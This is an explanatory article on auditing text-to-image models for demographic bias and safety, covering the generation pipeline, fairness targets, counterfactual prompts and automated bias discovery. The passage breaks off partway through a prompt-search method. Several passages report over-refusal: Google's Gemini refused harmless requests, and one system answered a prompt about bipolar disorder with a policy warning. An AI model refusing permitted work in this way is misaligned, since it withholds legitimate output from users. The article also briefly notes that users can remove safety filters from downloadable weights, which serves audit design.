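# Auditing generative image models for bias and safety before deployment

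## How a text-to-image system works and what an audit of it covers

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning model that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, and the models behind image generation in ChatGPT. People use these tools for advertising, teaching material, entertainment and public information. By November 2026, OpenAI's users were making 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

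A pre-deployment audit tests a text-to-image model, or the product built around it, against stated criteria before the public can use it. Auditors look for skewed or stereotyped depictions of people and for harmful or illegal pictures. Either problem can arise at several points between the prompt and the finished picture, so it helps to follow one prompt all the way through.

### From prompt to picture

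When a user types "a photo of an engineer", the prompt doesn't specify the engineer's gender, age, skin tone or clothes. A photograph has to show most of these, so the system must fill them in.

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) divides a current model into a text encoder, a generating network and a decoder. The text encoder is a language model that turns each word or word fragment of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared numerical space. Newer designs often use a large language model as the encoder. For instance, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model whose encoder is Qwen3-VL, which takes in both text and images.

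The encoder can already be skewed at this point, because it learned its associations from human text and captions. *LightFair* (2025) measured this skew in Stable Diffusion. For each of 80 occupations, it compared the embedding's distance from the average embedding of male pictures with its distance from the average for female pictures, then generated 500 images. Occupations with a larger gap between the two distances also had a larger gender imbalance in their images. This is a correlation in an older family of models, but it suggests that part of the bias arises before image generation begins.

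The generating network does the drawing. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, with the embeddings steering each step. Most current models learn this by flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x(σ) = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

At σ = 0 the picture is clean, and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the clean picture x₀ to the noise ε. To generate a picture, the computer starts with pure noise and moves in the opposite direction. At each step it lowers σ to σ′ and computes x(σ′) = x(σ) + (σ′ − σ)·v, where v is the network's prediction. Older diffusion models follow a different schedule and predict the noise itself. The difference hardly matters to an auditor, since both kinds of network learn which pictures tend to go with which words.

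The network may also exaggerate what it has learned. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement by Seshadri and colleagues in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training data. Such comparisons are imprecise because training captions often mention gender and the test prompt does not. *LightFair* reports the same tendency across six occupations, where the gap between "male" and "female" distances was wider for the generated images than for the text embeddings. Text distances and image distances are not on exactly the same scale, so the result supports amplification but does not show how large it is.

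Developers' training choices could also bias the model. The Qwen Team filter inappropriate pictures out of the training data at the first stage and later select for visual appeal. They then train the model using several automatic scorers, one of which rewards portraits for facial proportions and the texture of skin and hair. If pictures of one group pass such a filter or score well more often, the model will come to depict that group more often.

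All of this happens in a compressed version of the image, which the decoder expands into pixels. Smith and colleagues call the compression a bias bottleneck because details that are rare in the training data, such as particular skin tones, may not survive it. There is little direct evidence for this. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine neural networks that compress photographs of faces. As compression increased, African faces became lighter, while faces from other groups changed less. Human annotators confirmed the change. But these networks were not image generators, and at their lowest settings they compress images far more than a generator's decoder requires. The mechanism is plausible in text-to-image models but still needs to be tested there.

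### What the product adds

Most people use image models through products, where a language model often expands a short prompt into a detailed description first. The Qwen Team trains a separate module for this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can also search the web before generating an image. Rewriting can help the image match the request. When Abdulrahman and colleagues added a rewriter to one version of Stable Diffusion, the share of requirements that the images met rose from 37.7% to 50.8% on prompts whose content the model had to infer. But a rewriter that changes "an engineer" to "a middle-aged man in a hard hat" specifies the person's age and gender before the image model runs.

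In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied a practice similar to rewriting. Many recent models pass the prompt to their language model together with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user never sees. The researchers ran 1,024 prompts through eight models, generating ten images per prompt. Models that process the prompt with a large language model showed a stronger demographic skew than models with older encoders, but the models also differed in training data and size, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. The next test gives clearer evidence because the researchers changed only the system prompt. When they removed it, the embeddings of neutral job titles became less gendered.

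Filters come next, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several. A language model checks the request and can refuse it. A second model, the monitor, inspects the text and any uploaded picture before they reach the generator, and the finished picture before the user sees it. Filters can introduce a skew of their own if they block harmless requests about some groups more often than about others. Smith and colleagues describe a system that answered the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" with a content policy warning.

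### Auditing the model and auditing the system

Here, "model" means the encoder, the generating network and the decoder, and "system" means the model plus the prompt rewriting and filters around it. An audit of the model can produce different results from an audit of the system.

Park and colleagues made generated images markedly less biased without changing the generating network. They had the language model write a new system prompt for each request, aiming to vary whatever the user had left open. Qwen-Image's score on a standard test of whether images match their prompts barely moved, from 0.877 to 0.874. An auditor who tested that generator under one system prompt would have learned little about the product under another.

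The gap can be wider for safety. OpenAI tested its whole system with prompts its staff had designed to produce forbidden images. For the model it calls Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and a forbidden picture got through in 1.09% of cases. For sexual content, the figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. "Blocked" means the user saw no image, whether or not the generator had drawn one. People outside the company therefore can't use these numbers to work out how the model behaves without the safeguards, and it may behave much worse.

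An auditor should focus on the whole system if the developer is about to release an app. If the public will get downloadable weights, the model has to pass without its filters, because they may not be included and users can remove them if they are. In both cases, the result applies only to the version and settings tested. OpenAI has already replaced Images 2.5, for example, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for version 2.6.

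### Seeds, adapters and access

Generation starts from noise produced by a random-number generator, and a number called the seed determines that noise. The same model, prompt, settings and seed produce the same picture. With a new seed, a prompt for an engineer produces a different engineer. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the seed alone can change the composition, the quality and even how well the picture fits the prompt. In an earlier experiment with Stable Diffusion 2.1, described in *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), prompts asked for a set number of objects against a background. One seed produced 14 correct images out of 16, and another produced 3.

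The noise also has some influence on who appears, but the model's own strong tendencies limit it. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a search for starting noise that would make the neutral prompt "photo of a doctor" show a person of a chosen race and gender. Searching directly with the neutral prompt often failed, so the researchers had to begin with a prompt that named the gender, such as "photo of a female doctor", and then switch to the neutral one.

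An auditor therefore needs many seeds per prompt, since a single image is almost no evidence of what a model usually generates. When comparing two prompts, the auditor should also run both on the same seeds. Otherwise, differences between the images may come from the seeds rather than the prompts.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small add-on set of weights. Training leaves the model's large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. The file is small and easy to share. Abdulrahman and colleagues trained an adapter for the text encoder of a medium-sized model, and it worked without retraining in two larger models that use the same encoder. *LightFair* used an adapter to reduce gender skew. Others can train one that adds a skew or a forbidden subject, so a clean result for the base model does not cover the model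 with an adapter attached.

How much of this an auditor can examine depends on access. With black-box access, which is often all that developers grant outsiders, the auditor can only send prompts and look at the images. That is enough to establish that a skew exists, for example by counting how many of a thousand generated engineers are women. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and alter the weights and internal states, which can help to find the part of the system that causes the skew. The embedding distances in *LightFair* and the search for noise both required white-box access.

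### What auditors ask, and who they are

An audit for bias examines whom the images show and how they are portrayed. Most research has concentrated on gender. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies, of which 32 covered gender and only 6 covered culture and geography. In such work, "gender" means the gender that a viewer perceives, because a generated person has no gender identity. Auditors also need to check how people are portrayed, not only count them. Park and colleagues found that the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair, though it mentioned neither trait.

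A safety audit tests whether a model produces forbidden images, such as sexual pictures of real people or extremist propaganda. It should also check for over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. A good safety result doesn't show whether a model is biased. The tests in OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, for example, sort outcomes by type of forbidden content, and none of them measures who appears in the permitted images. Some faults are both safety and bias problems. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that sexualises one gender more than the other in response to comparable prompts.

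The developer is usually the first to run such tests. Its staff have full access and can fix problems before release, but they are judging their own product. A contractor offers an outside view and may also get deep access, but the developer pays it and normally sets the scope. An independent party chooses its own questions and publishes on its own terms, but it often has no more access than an ordinary user, in which case it can begin only after release. Downloadable weights give it more access, and academic groups such as Park's rely on them.

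### The order of work

An audit begins by setting criteria. Luna and colleagues propose a standard card on which the auditor records where people will use the images, how bias might appear there, what harm it could cause and which measurements would detect it. The same skew matters more in forensic images for the police than in pictures for a creative project. At this stage the auditor also chooses a target, meaning the mix of people or the level of performance that will count as fair, and a pass mark, meaning the largest acceptable departure from that target.

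The next step is controlled generation, and *Strike a POSE* (2026) is a careful example. Every prompt follows one template, "A realistic photograph of a [man or woman] working as [occupation]", and the 20 occupations range from 2.9% to 92.1% women in the US workforce. Because the prompt states the gender, the experiment examines how the model depicts men and women at work, not how often it generates each. The researchers used one set of seeds to discover the stereotypes and another to tune their remedy, then reported the remedy's success only on a third set, of 1,000 image pairs per model. Without that separation, a remedy could look good merely because it suited the seeds used to develop it.

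Next, people or an attribute classifier must label what the images show. Park and colleagues had a general vision-language model answer questions about each image and checked its answers against two other models. The three largely agreed, but models can share a mistake that a human viewer would catch.

Auditors use the labels to estimate how far the model's output is from the target, with a margin of error. They then compare that distance with the pass mark to decide whether to release the model, repair it, or restrict its use. However, Smith and colleagues found that most studies report a skew or measure the distance to an ideal without stating how large a distance would be too much.

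## Deciding what a fair set of images would be

An auditor can count the women in a model's images of engineers, but calling the result fair or unfair also requires a view of what the count should be. Smith and colleagues use "bias" for the measured difference and "fairness" for the standard used to judge it. They found that researchers often fail to separate the two. Some papers presented as studies of bias compare their images with official statistics, which already treats the statistics as a standard of fairness.

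### Six types of bias

The survey sorts the biases that researchers have measured into six types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some groups appear more often than others, though the prompt names none | Mostly men for a neutral job title |
| Stereotyping | The model links a group to a role, trait or setting that the prompt did not mention | Dark-skinned people for "a person stealing" |
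| Amplification | The shares of groups move away from those in the training data | 10% women for "engineer", against 25% in the training images |
| Composition | In a scene with several people, the model swaps them into the expected roles | A woman feeding a boy for "boy feeding woman" |
| Censorship | Filters suppress or alter content about some identities | A policy warning for a prompt about a person with bipolar disorder |
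| Fidelity | Pictures are less accurate for some groups | White torsos with Black limbs |

A head count can reveal representation bias and, if the training data are available, amplification. It misses the rest.

### Three targets

Smith and colleagues found three targets in use. The simplest gives every group the same share. With K groups, the target for each is

qᵢ = 1/K

so with two gender categories, half the engineers should be women. The argument for equal shares is that a prompt for "an engineer" gives no reason to prefer either gender. The target also needs no outside data, so it works for prompts such as "a friendly person", for which no statistics exist.

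The main objection is that equal shares ignore how common each group is, and so misinform wherever the make-up of a population is a matter of fact. The result also depends on how the auditor draws the categories. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) used seven racial categories, including East Asian and Southeast Asian. Equal shares would give these two groups 28.6% of the images between them, but only 16.7% if the auditor merged them into one category.

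Another target copies a real population:

qᵢ = rᵢ

where rᵢ is the group's share of, say, the engineers employed in a particular country and year. Its supporters can point to accuracy. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. If that is a reason to object to a set with too few women, it is also a reason to object to a half-female set when a fifth of engineers are women.

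But a workforce figure includes the effects of past exclusion, and a model that reproduces it keeps making those effects look normal. Naik and Nushi, who used US figures as their reference, accept this. They say that matching the figures would not make a model fair and would show only that it does not worsen the existing bias.

The remaining target concerns quality. If Q is a score for realism, or for how well a picture fits its prompt, then for any two groups a and b the averages should be equal:

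E[Q | a] = E[Q | b]

An audit can require that someone who asks for a female roofer gets as good a picture as someone who asks for a male one. This standard avoids the question of how many engineers should be women. Older models often failed to meet it. In Naik and Nushi's tests of the first version of Stable Diffusion, 60% of the images for "a male administrative assistant" showed women, and 24% of those for "a female police officer" showed men. For most occupations, the generated images also looked more like photographs from a search engine when the prompt named the gender that the model already favoured for that job.

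However, a model can meet the equal-quality standard and still draw only men for "an engineer", as long as it draws women equally well on request. Automatic scores of how well images match their prompts, which often rely on CLIP, can also be skewed. Kuchlous et al. found in *Bias Begets Bias* that when the embeddings behind these scores are biased, models that represent groups evenly score lower. An auditor who relied on such a score could rate the skewed model higher.

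### One set of images, several verdicts

Suppose an auditor runs the prompt "a photo of an engineer" with 400 different seeds and labels the person as a woman in 120 of the images, or 30%. The auditor accepts any share within 10 percentage points of the target. For now, this example assumes the labels are correct and ignores sampling error. The US workforce shares for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

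| Target | Women in the target | Distance of the 30% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points below | Fail |
| US architecture and engineering workers | 19.3% | 10.7 points above | Fail |
| US civil engineers | 21.8% | 8.2 points above | Pass |
| US mechanical engineers | 11.2% | 18.8 points above | Fail |

The failures have opposite remedies. The developer would need 80 more women among the 400 images to reach equal shares, but 43 fewer to match the architecture and engineering workforce.

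No single official category matches "engineer" exactly. The 19.3% group also includes architects, drafters and technicians. Women make up about 17% of workers across the nine kinds of engineer with a published share. Many software developers also have "engineer" in their job title, but the official figures list them under computer and mathematical occupations. Women make up 20.3% of software developers.

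The year also matters. In 2024, women held 613,000 of 3,552,000 architecture and engineering jobs, or 17.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The two-point rise by 2025 may not be entirely real, because a government shutdown prevented the collection of data for October 2025, and the bureau warns that its annual averages for 2025 are not strictly comparable with those of other years. All these figures describe only the United States, while many image products have users around the world.

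Because many figures are defensible, an auditor who picked the target after seeing the images could choose the figure for civil engineers and report a pass. The auditor should set the target, including the population and the year, before generating any images. Reporting how far the images are from other targets is still useful, as long as everyone knows which one the release decision depends on.

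The count of 120 women doesn't show whether the model's pictures of women are as good as its pictures of men. To test that, the auditor would have to ask for male and female engineers separately and compare the pictures.

### Targets without pass marks

The 10-point limit in this example was arbitrary, but it at least allowed the audit to reach a verdict. Smith and colleagues use "target fairness" for audits that only name an ideal and "threshold fairness" for audits that also set a pass mark. Most studies set no pass mark. Smith and colleagues list eight studies as examples of target fairness but only two clear cases of threshold fairness, along with three more that come close but set no pass mark.

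In their view, a target is enough for exploring a model's behaviour or comparing it with other models, but a claim that a model is fair or fit for release also needs a pass mark chosen in advance. Without one, a developer can call a model fair after any reduction in a gap, and readers can't compare what different studies call acceptable. The same problem arises when the target is equal quality, because most studies assume that the gap should be zero without saying how large a gap could be due to chance.

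The best-known result of this kind comes from Naik and Nushi, who tested DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion on 43 occupations, with 50 images for each. Three crowd workers labelled every image, and the majority label counted. DALL-E 2's share of women came within five percentage points of the 2022 US workforce figure in only 8 occupations, and Stable Diffusion's in 7. The models had broadly learned which jobs employ more women, but not how many more. Across occupations, their shares correlated with the official ones at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, yet DALL-E 2, for example, showed almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers.

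Part of the shortfall could be chance, since 50 images is a small sample. But for an occupation that is half female, a model that matched the workforce perfectly would land within the five-point band in just over half of such tests, far more often than 8 times in 43. The mismatch was therefore real, though the models tested are now several generations old.

The study also shows that the survey's distinction is hard to apply. Smith and colleagues cite the study as target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another. Naik and Nushi used the five-point band to describe the results. Although it looks like a pass mark, they did not say how many of the 43 occupations a model would need to get right.

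### Comparing a model with its training data

A developer who finds a skew will want to know whether the model copied it from the training data or made it worse, because the answer affects the remedy. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation they calculated

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

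where G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T is the percentage among the training images. A positive A means that the model has moved further from an even split. In their engineer example, G was 10 and T was 25, so A was 40 − 25 = 15 points. Across 62 occupations and four prompts, version 1.4 had an average of 12.57 points.

The researchers then found a flaw in the comparison. Their prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did, and caption writers seemed to mention it more when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions named the gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. The full training set therefore included many images of women that the results of a gender-neutral prompt would not be expected to reflect. Among engineers whose captions gave no gender, 10% were women, the same as in the generated images,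 so A is zero on that comparison.

When Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that named a gender, the average amplification for version 1.4 fell from 12.57 to 8.66 points. When they also chose the captions most similar to the prompts, it fell to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68. That last figure is a lower bound, because some captions, such as those that say "female mechanic", tell the model which gender to show. For captions without gender words, the average was 2.05. Most of the apparent amplification in these models therefore came from differences between the prompts and the training captions, but a small part remained unexplained.

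More recent work shows that the way a model is run can also reduce or amplify the bias in its training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small models on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, so that they knew how often each digit appeared with its usual colour. They then varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers each step of generation. At low guidance, a model could generate the usual pairing less often than it appeared in the training data, while at high guidance the same model generated it more often.

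They also prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. This change is small compared with the original skew, but it could determine whether a borderline model passes an audit. An auditor should therefore test the settings that the product will use and record them with the result.

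Roos and colleagues add that "amplification" makes sense only relative to a stated baseline. A model that shows a smaller share of women than the workforce has may only have copied its training data. If that data is badly skewed, a model can miss every fairness target without amplifying the skew.

### Why one target does not fit every prompt

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users had asked for historical figures, such as German soldiers of 1943, and received racially diverse groups that were wrong for the period. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense. It also said the system had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

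Google's explanation gave no target shares, so we can't tell from the episode what would have happened with a particular mix. But the episode shows that a rule that is reasonable for "an engineer" can produce inaccurate images when a system applies it to every prompt. An audit that used only modern job titles could have missed the problem, and might have rewarded the tuning that caused it.

Real-world statistics would not be a fair target for every prompt. For "a person suspected of a crime", an auditor could use arrest records, but these partly reflect where and whom the police choose to search. A model that matched the records would reproduce the effects of those choices in its images of suspects.

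### Declaring a target for each prompt

One approach is to set a target for each prompt and state its source. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that does this. The user chooses a standard, such as equal shares or the population of a given country. A language model, GPT-4o in the paper's tests, then looks for suitable statistics and returns the groups, their shares, its sources and a confidence score. For "doctor", one answer was 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82.

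The system divides the planned number of images N among the groups, so that group i gets about qᵢN of them. It writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and keeps a record of the target and its sources. If the language model finds no reliable statistics, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types, unless the user has set another default. Nizam and Davis measure the distance between the observed shares pᵢ and the target as

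error = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

For the 400 engineers, this gives 0.08 against equal shares and about 0.02 against the 19.3% workforce figure.

Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations and six other descriptions on four older image models. In their main model, a version of Stable Diffusion, people with the two darkest skin types made up under 2% of the images for high-status jobs and over 48% for low-status ones. With equal weights for the groups, the average error across the 30 occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030. Two earlier methods raised the error to 0.378 and 0.335 because they filled the images with dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the model responds more strongly to words for dark skin.

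These results show that a system can steer images towards a declared balance. They are much weaker evidence that it can meet targets based on statistics. Workforce data use racial categories, but the researchers measured skin tone, and the two do not correspond exactly. The errors above therefore measure how far the images were from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, and there is no comparable figure for a sourced racial target. Nizam and Davis also acknowledge that the language model may supply wrong statistics.

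They also did not test any historical prompts, the kind of request that Gemini got wrong, and the system might well fail on them. If GPT-4o found no reliable figures for the soldiers of a medieval army, the system would default to equal shares of all six skin types, which could repeat Google's mistake.

Targets are also harder to set for longer prompts. Li, Chang and Chen point out in *How Bias Binds* that every object in a prompt can carry its own associations. In "an assistant wearing a pink hat", the hat may push the model towards drawing a woman. No labour survey provides a target for such a specific prompt, and an auditor can't write a separate one for every sentence that users might type.

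An auditor can still adopt the declaration without the automatic system. Before the test, the auditor sorts the prompts into classes and writes down a target for each, with its source, categories and pass mark. The target might be equal shares for descriptions such as "a friendly person", and either equal shares or a workforce figure for modern job titles. For historical prompts, people who know the period need to judge whether the pictures are accurate instead. Developers and critics can then see which targets were chosen, though they may still disagree with them.

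## Changing one attribute at a time through the prompt

After declaring a target, the auditor can begin generating images. Counting the people who appear for "an engineer" shows what the model does by default. To learn how the images change when a user asks for "an elderly engineer", the auditor has to compare the results of the two prompts. This comparison requires only black-box access.

### Counterfactual pairs

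The auditor writes a neutral prompt p₀, such as "a photo of an engineer", and a version p₁ that names one attribute, such as "a photo of an elderly engineer". Both run on the same n seeds. An outcome Y turns each image into a number, for example 1 if the person wears glasses and 0 if not. If I(p, s) is the image for prompt p and seed s, the estimated effect of naming the attribute is

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Y(I(p₁, sᵢ)) − Y(I(p₀, sᵢ))]

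Suppose that across 100 seeds, the engineer wears glasses in 30 images from the neutral prompt and 48 images from the elderly prompt. Then Δ is 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The two images from each seed form a counterfactual pair.

Park and colleagues write a generated image as x = g(e, ε), where e is the text embedding and ε is the noise. The seed fixes ε, and adding a word to the prompt changes e. Apart from chance, the average difference between images made with and without the word is the same whether or not the seeds are matched. Matching them makes the estimate more precise, but only if the two images from each seed resemble each other, and often they don't.

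The embedding also acts at every step of generation. In the diffusion models that Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, describe, each step uses the prediction

(1 + w)·f(xₜ, p) − w·f(xₜ, "")

where xₜ is the unfinished picture, f is the network's output, "" is an empty prompt and w sets the strength of the guidance. Both prompts start from the same noise, but their pictures differ after one step. From then on, the network works with a different unfinished picture as well as a different prompt, and a larger w widens the gap. Because the early steps settle the layout, the elderly engineer may end up in another room, facing the other way. In a product, the prompt rewriter may also expand the two prompts into quite different descriptions.

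### Objects that change with the intended owner

Changing one attribute in the prompt can also reveal bias in how a model depicts objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether everyday objects look different when the prompt says who they are for. Its method, the Stereotyped Object Diagnostic Audit (SODA), compares whole sets of images instead of pairs, so it doesn't need shared seeds.

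The neutral prompt for a car was "car, one product only, no people". Nine other prompts each added one group, as in "car for women, one product only, no people". The groups were young adults, middle-aged people and elderly people; men and women; and White, Black, Asian and Latinx people. The researchers did the same for laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. Five models each generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000 images.

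They then described each image by eight attributes. Four applied to every object: product colour, background colour, whether the product had text on it, and whether the background did. To find the other four, they gave GPT-4o 20 sample images for each model and object, without the group names, and asked which features varied. For cars, these included body type and headlights. GPT-4o then labelled all the images, and a human annotator agreed with 92.3% of 1,040 sampled labels.

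The labels give a distribution for each attribute under each prompt, such as 14 silver cars and 6 black ones. SODA measures the distance between two distributions P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no value in common. If every neutral car is a sedan and half the cars for women are hatchbacks, it is 0.31. SODA builds two of its three scores on this distance:

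- The Base vs. Demographic Divergence Score (BDS) is the distance between the neutral prompt and the prompt for one group, averaged over the attributes.
- The Cross-Demographic Disparity Score (CDS) is the distance between two groups, such as men and women, averaged over the attributes and over all pairs of groups in that dimension.
- The Visual Attribute Concentration Score (VAC) measures how uniform the images for one prompt are. For each attribute it is 1 − H/H_max, where H = −Σ P log₂ P is the entropy of the distribution and H_max is its largest possible value. A score of 1 means that all the images share one value.

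Prompts for elderly people moved the images furthest from the neutral ones, with an average BDS of 0.302, followed by women at 0.295 and Latinx people at 0.291. Prompts for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234) moved them least. Choi and colleagues conclude that the neutral images most resemble those for middle-aged and White customers. The distances support this, but they don't prove that the model assumes a middle-aged owner, because the words "for middle-aged people" may carry little information about how a toaster should look.

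Chance also adds to these scores, because two sets of 20 images rarely match exactly. For each of the 360 combinations of model, object and group, the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce. The observed distance was significant at the 1% level in 269 combinations, which were spread very unevenly across the models.

| Model | Average VAC | Significant shifts, out of 72 |
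|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.633 | 62 |
| GPT Image-1 | 0.547 | 70 |
| Flux 2 Pro | 0.511 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.401 | 18 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.343 | 52 |

Stable Diffusion XL ignored the instruction to show a single product and no people in 56.4% of its images, and Imagen 4 ignored it in 22.2%. Such failures make a set of images look more varied, so these two models' low concentration should not count in their favor.

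One of the largest differences between groups was in car body type, where GPT Image-1 drew mostly sedans for men and hatchbacks or compact cars for women (CDS of 1.0). The researchers measured colour for every model and object, and found a CDS of 0.730 for gender, 0.638 for ethnicity and 0.445 for age.

Choi and colleagues also report 852 cases, or 26.6%, in which all 20 images shared the same value. The percentage fits a total of 3,200 cases, which counts each of the eight attributes separately and includes the neutral prompts. It therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the prompts produced identical products. Some of the uniformity is also unrelated to the group, since GPT Image-1 made every toaster silver when the prompt named no group. The group's effect is clearer where the value changed with the group. For example, 90% of the toasters for women were light pink.

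Men and women may really prefer different products, as Choi and colleagues accept. SODA includes no data on what people buy, so it can't show in general that a model exaggerates a preference. But all 20 of the laptops Flux 2 Pro generated for women are rose gold, and it is hard to imagine a survey of women's tastes that would match.

The researchers then tested a simple remedy on three models, using images of cars and sofas. Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt cut the CDS by 30.9% on average. The VAC fell by 5.5% for Flux 2 Pro but rose by 9.9% for GPT Image-1 and 19.3% for Qwen-Image, although the overall change was not statistically significant. GPT Image-1's cars for men and for women became more alike because nearly all of them converged on one design, which an auditor who looked only at the gap between groups would have counted as a success.

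### Surnames, places and jobs in place of race

American courts and agencies often lack direct evidence of racial discrimination, so they look at neutral facts that correlate with race, such as a person's neighbourhood or surname. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to image models in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They request a plain portrait, in the style of an ID photo, of "a person who works as a [occupation]", "a person from [geographic area]" or "a person with the last name [surname]", and never mention race in the prompt.

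The researchers chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, drawing on those with the highest share of each racial group. They generated 100 images per prompt on each of three models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the people into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and other. Data from the US Census Bureau gave the real shares for each occupation, place and surname, so every prompt had its own benchmark. The distance between the two is the total variation distance:

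TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) is the share of race x in the images and Q(x) its share in the census data. A TVD of 0.31 means that 31% of the images would have to show someone of another race to match the benchmark.

| Model | Places | Occupations | Surnames | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

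All three models showed too few Black people by this standard. Imagen 4 Fast had the largest shortfall, and its images fell below the census share wherever that share was above 5%. For "a person from Baltimore", it showed far more White people than the other two models did. The models came close to the census for surnames with a distinct national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim (TVD below 0.1 for each), but did worse on surnames that many Black Americans have.

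Stable Diffusion's output was furthest from the US census, yet it had the darkest and most varied skin tones. It differed from the census partly because it showed many Asian people, for example as chief executives. Mucher and colleagues point out that its output is closer to the world's population than to the US population. The occupation and surname prompts don't name a country, so a developer with users worldwide could reasonably reject the American benchmark. The researchers don't claim that matching the census would be fair.

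The results also depend on the labels, which were unreliable for Hispanic people, and on the model versions tested. The researchers used the fast, cheap version of each model to save money.

A surname or a city has an advantage over a racial label because people normally mention such details when describing someone. But it also conveys more than race. People from Baltimore differ from other Americans in other ways too, and the model may respond to any of those differences. This would spoil a comparison between two cities, but it matters less when the auditor compares the images generated for each city with that city's own census figures.

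### Finding biases that nobody listed

SODA and the proxy method both start from a list of groups. An auditor who works only from a list will miss anything not on it, so several researchers have tried to generate the list automatically.

An early attempt came from Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*. For each prompt, a language model from the GPT-3 family suggested ways in which the images might be biased and wrote counterfactual prompts for each. Stable Diffusion generated 48 images per prompt, and a vision-language model answered questions about them. The researchers turned the answers into counts of concepts, such as "man" or "serious", and compared the neutral images with each counterfactual set:

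CAS = Σ min(w₀, w₁) / Σ max(w₀, w₁)

where w₀ and w₁ are the frequencies of a concept in the two sets. If the neutral images are much closer to one counterfactual set than to the others, the model has a strong default. For "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly drew serious Greek men.

Paid crowd workers agreed with 90% of the biases that the language model suggested. Its suggestions covered only 54% of the biases that the workers considered relevant, but 87% of the social ones, such as gender and age.

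*OpenBias* (2024) worked from existing captions. A language model proposed biases for each caption, the image model generated images from the caption using many seeds, and a vision-language model answered a question about each image. The severity score rose as the answers became more uniform, much like SODA's VAC. *AutoDebias* (2025) reported 91.6% accuracy in detecting biases, against 31.1% for OpenBias. That comparison used AutoDebias's own benchmark, which includes details such as spiky hair that OpenBias was not designed to find.

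These methods need someone to supply the prompts or captions. Plitsis and colleagues automated that step as well, in work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their Bias-Guided Prompt Search looks for prompts that sound neutral but produce mostly men, say, or mostly women. It works as follows:

1. A language model, under instructions not to mention gender, starts writing several prompts at once and proposes possible next words for each.
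2. The image model takes one denoising step with each candidate prompt, on ten samples of noise. A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability that the finished image would show a man.
3. The program scores each candidate s by J = log P(s) + λ log p̄. Here P(s) is the probability that the language model gives to the text, p̄ is the average of the classifier's ten estimates, and λ sets how much the bias counts.
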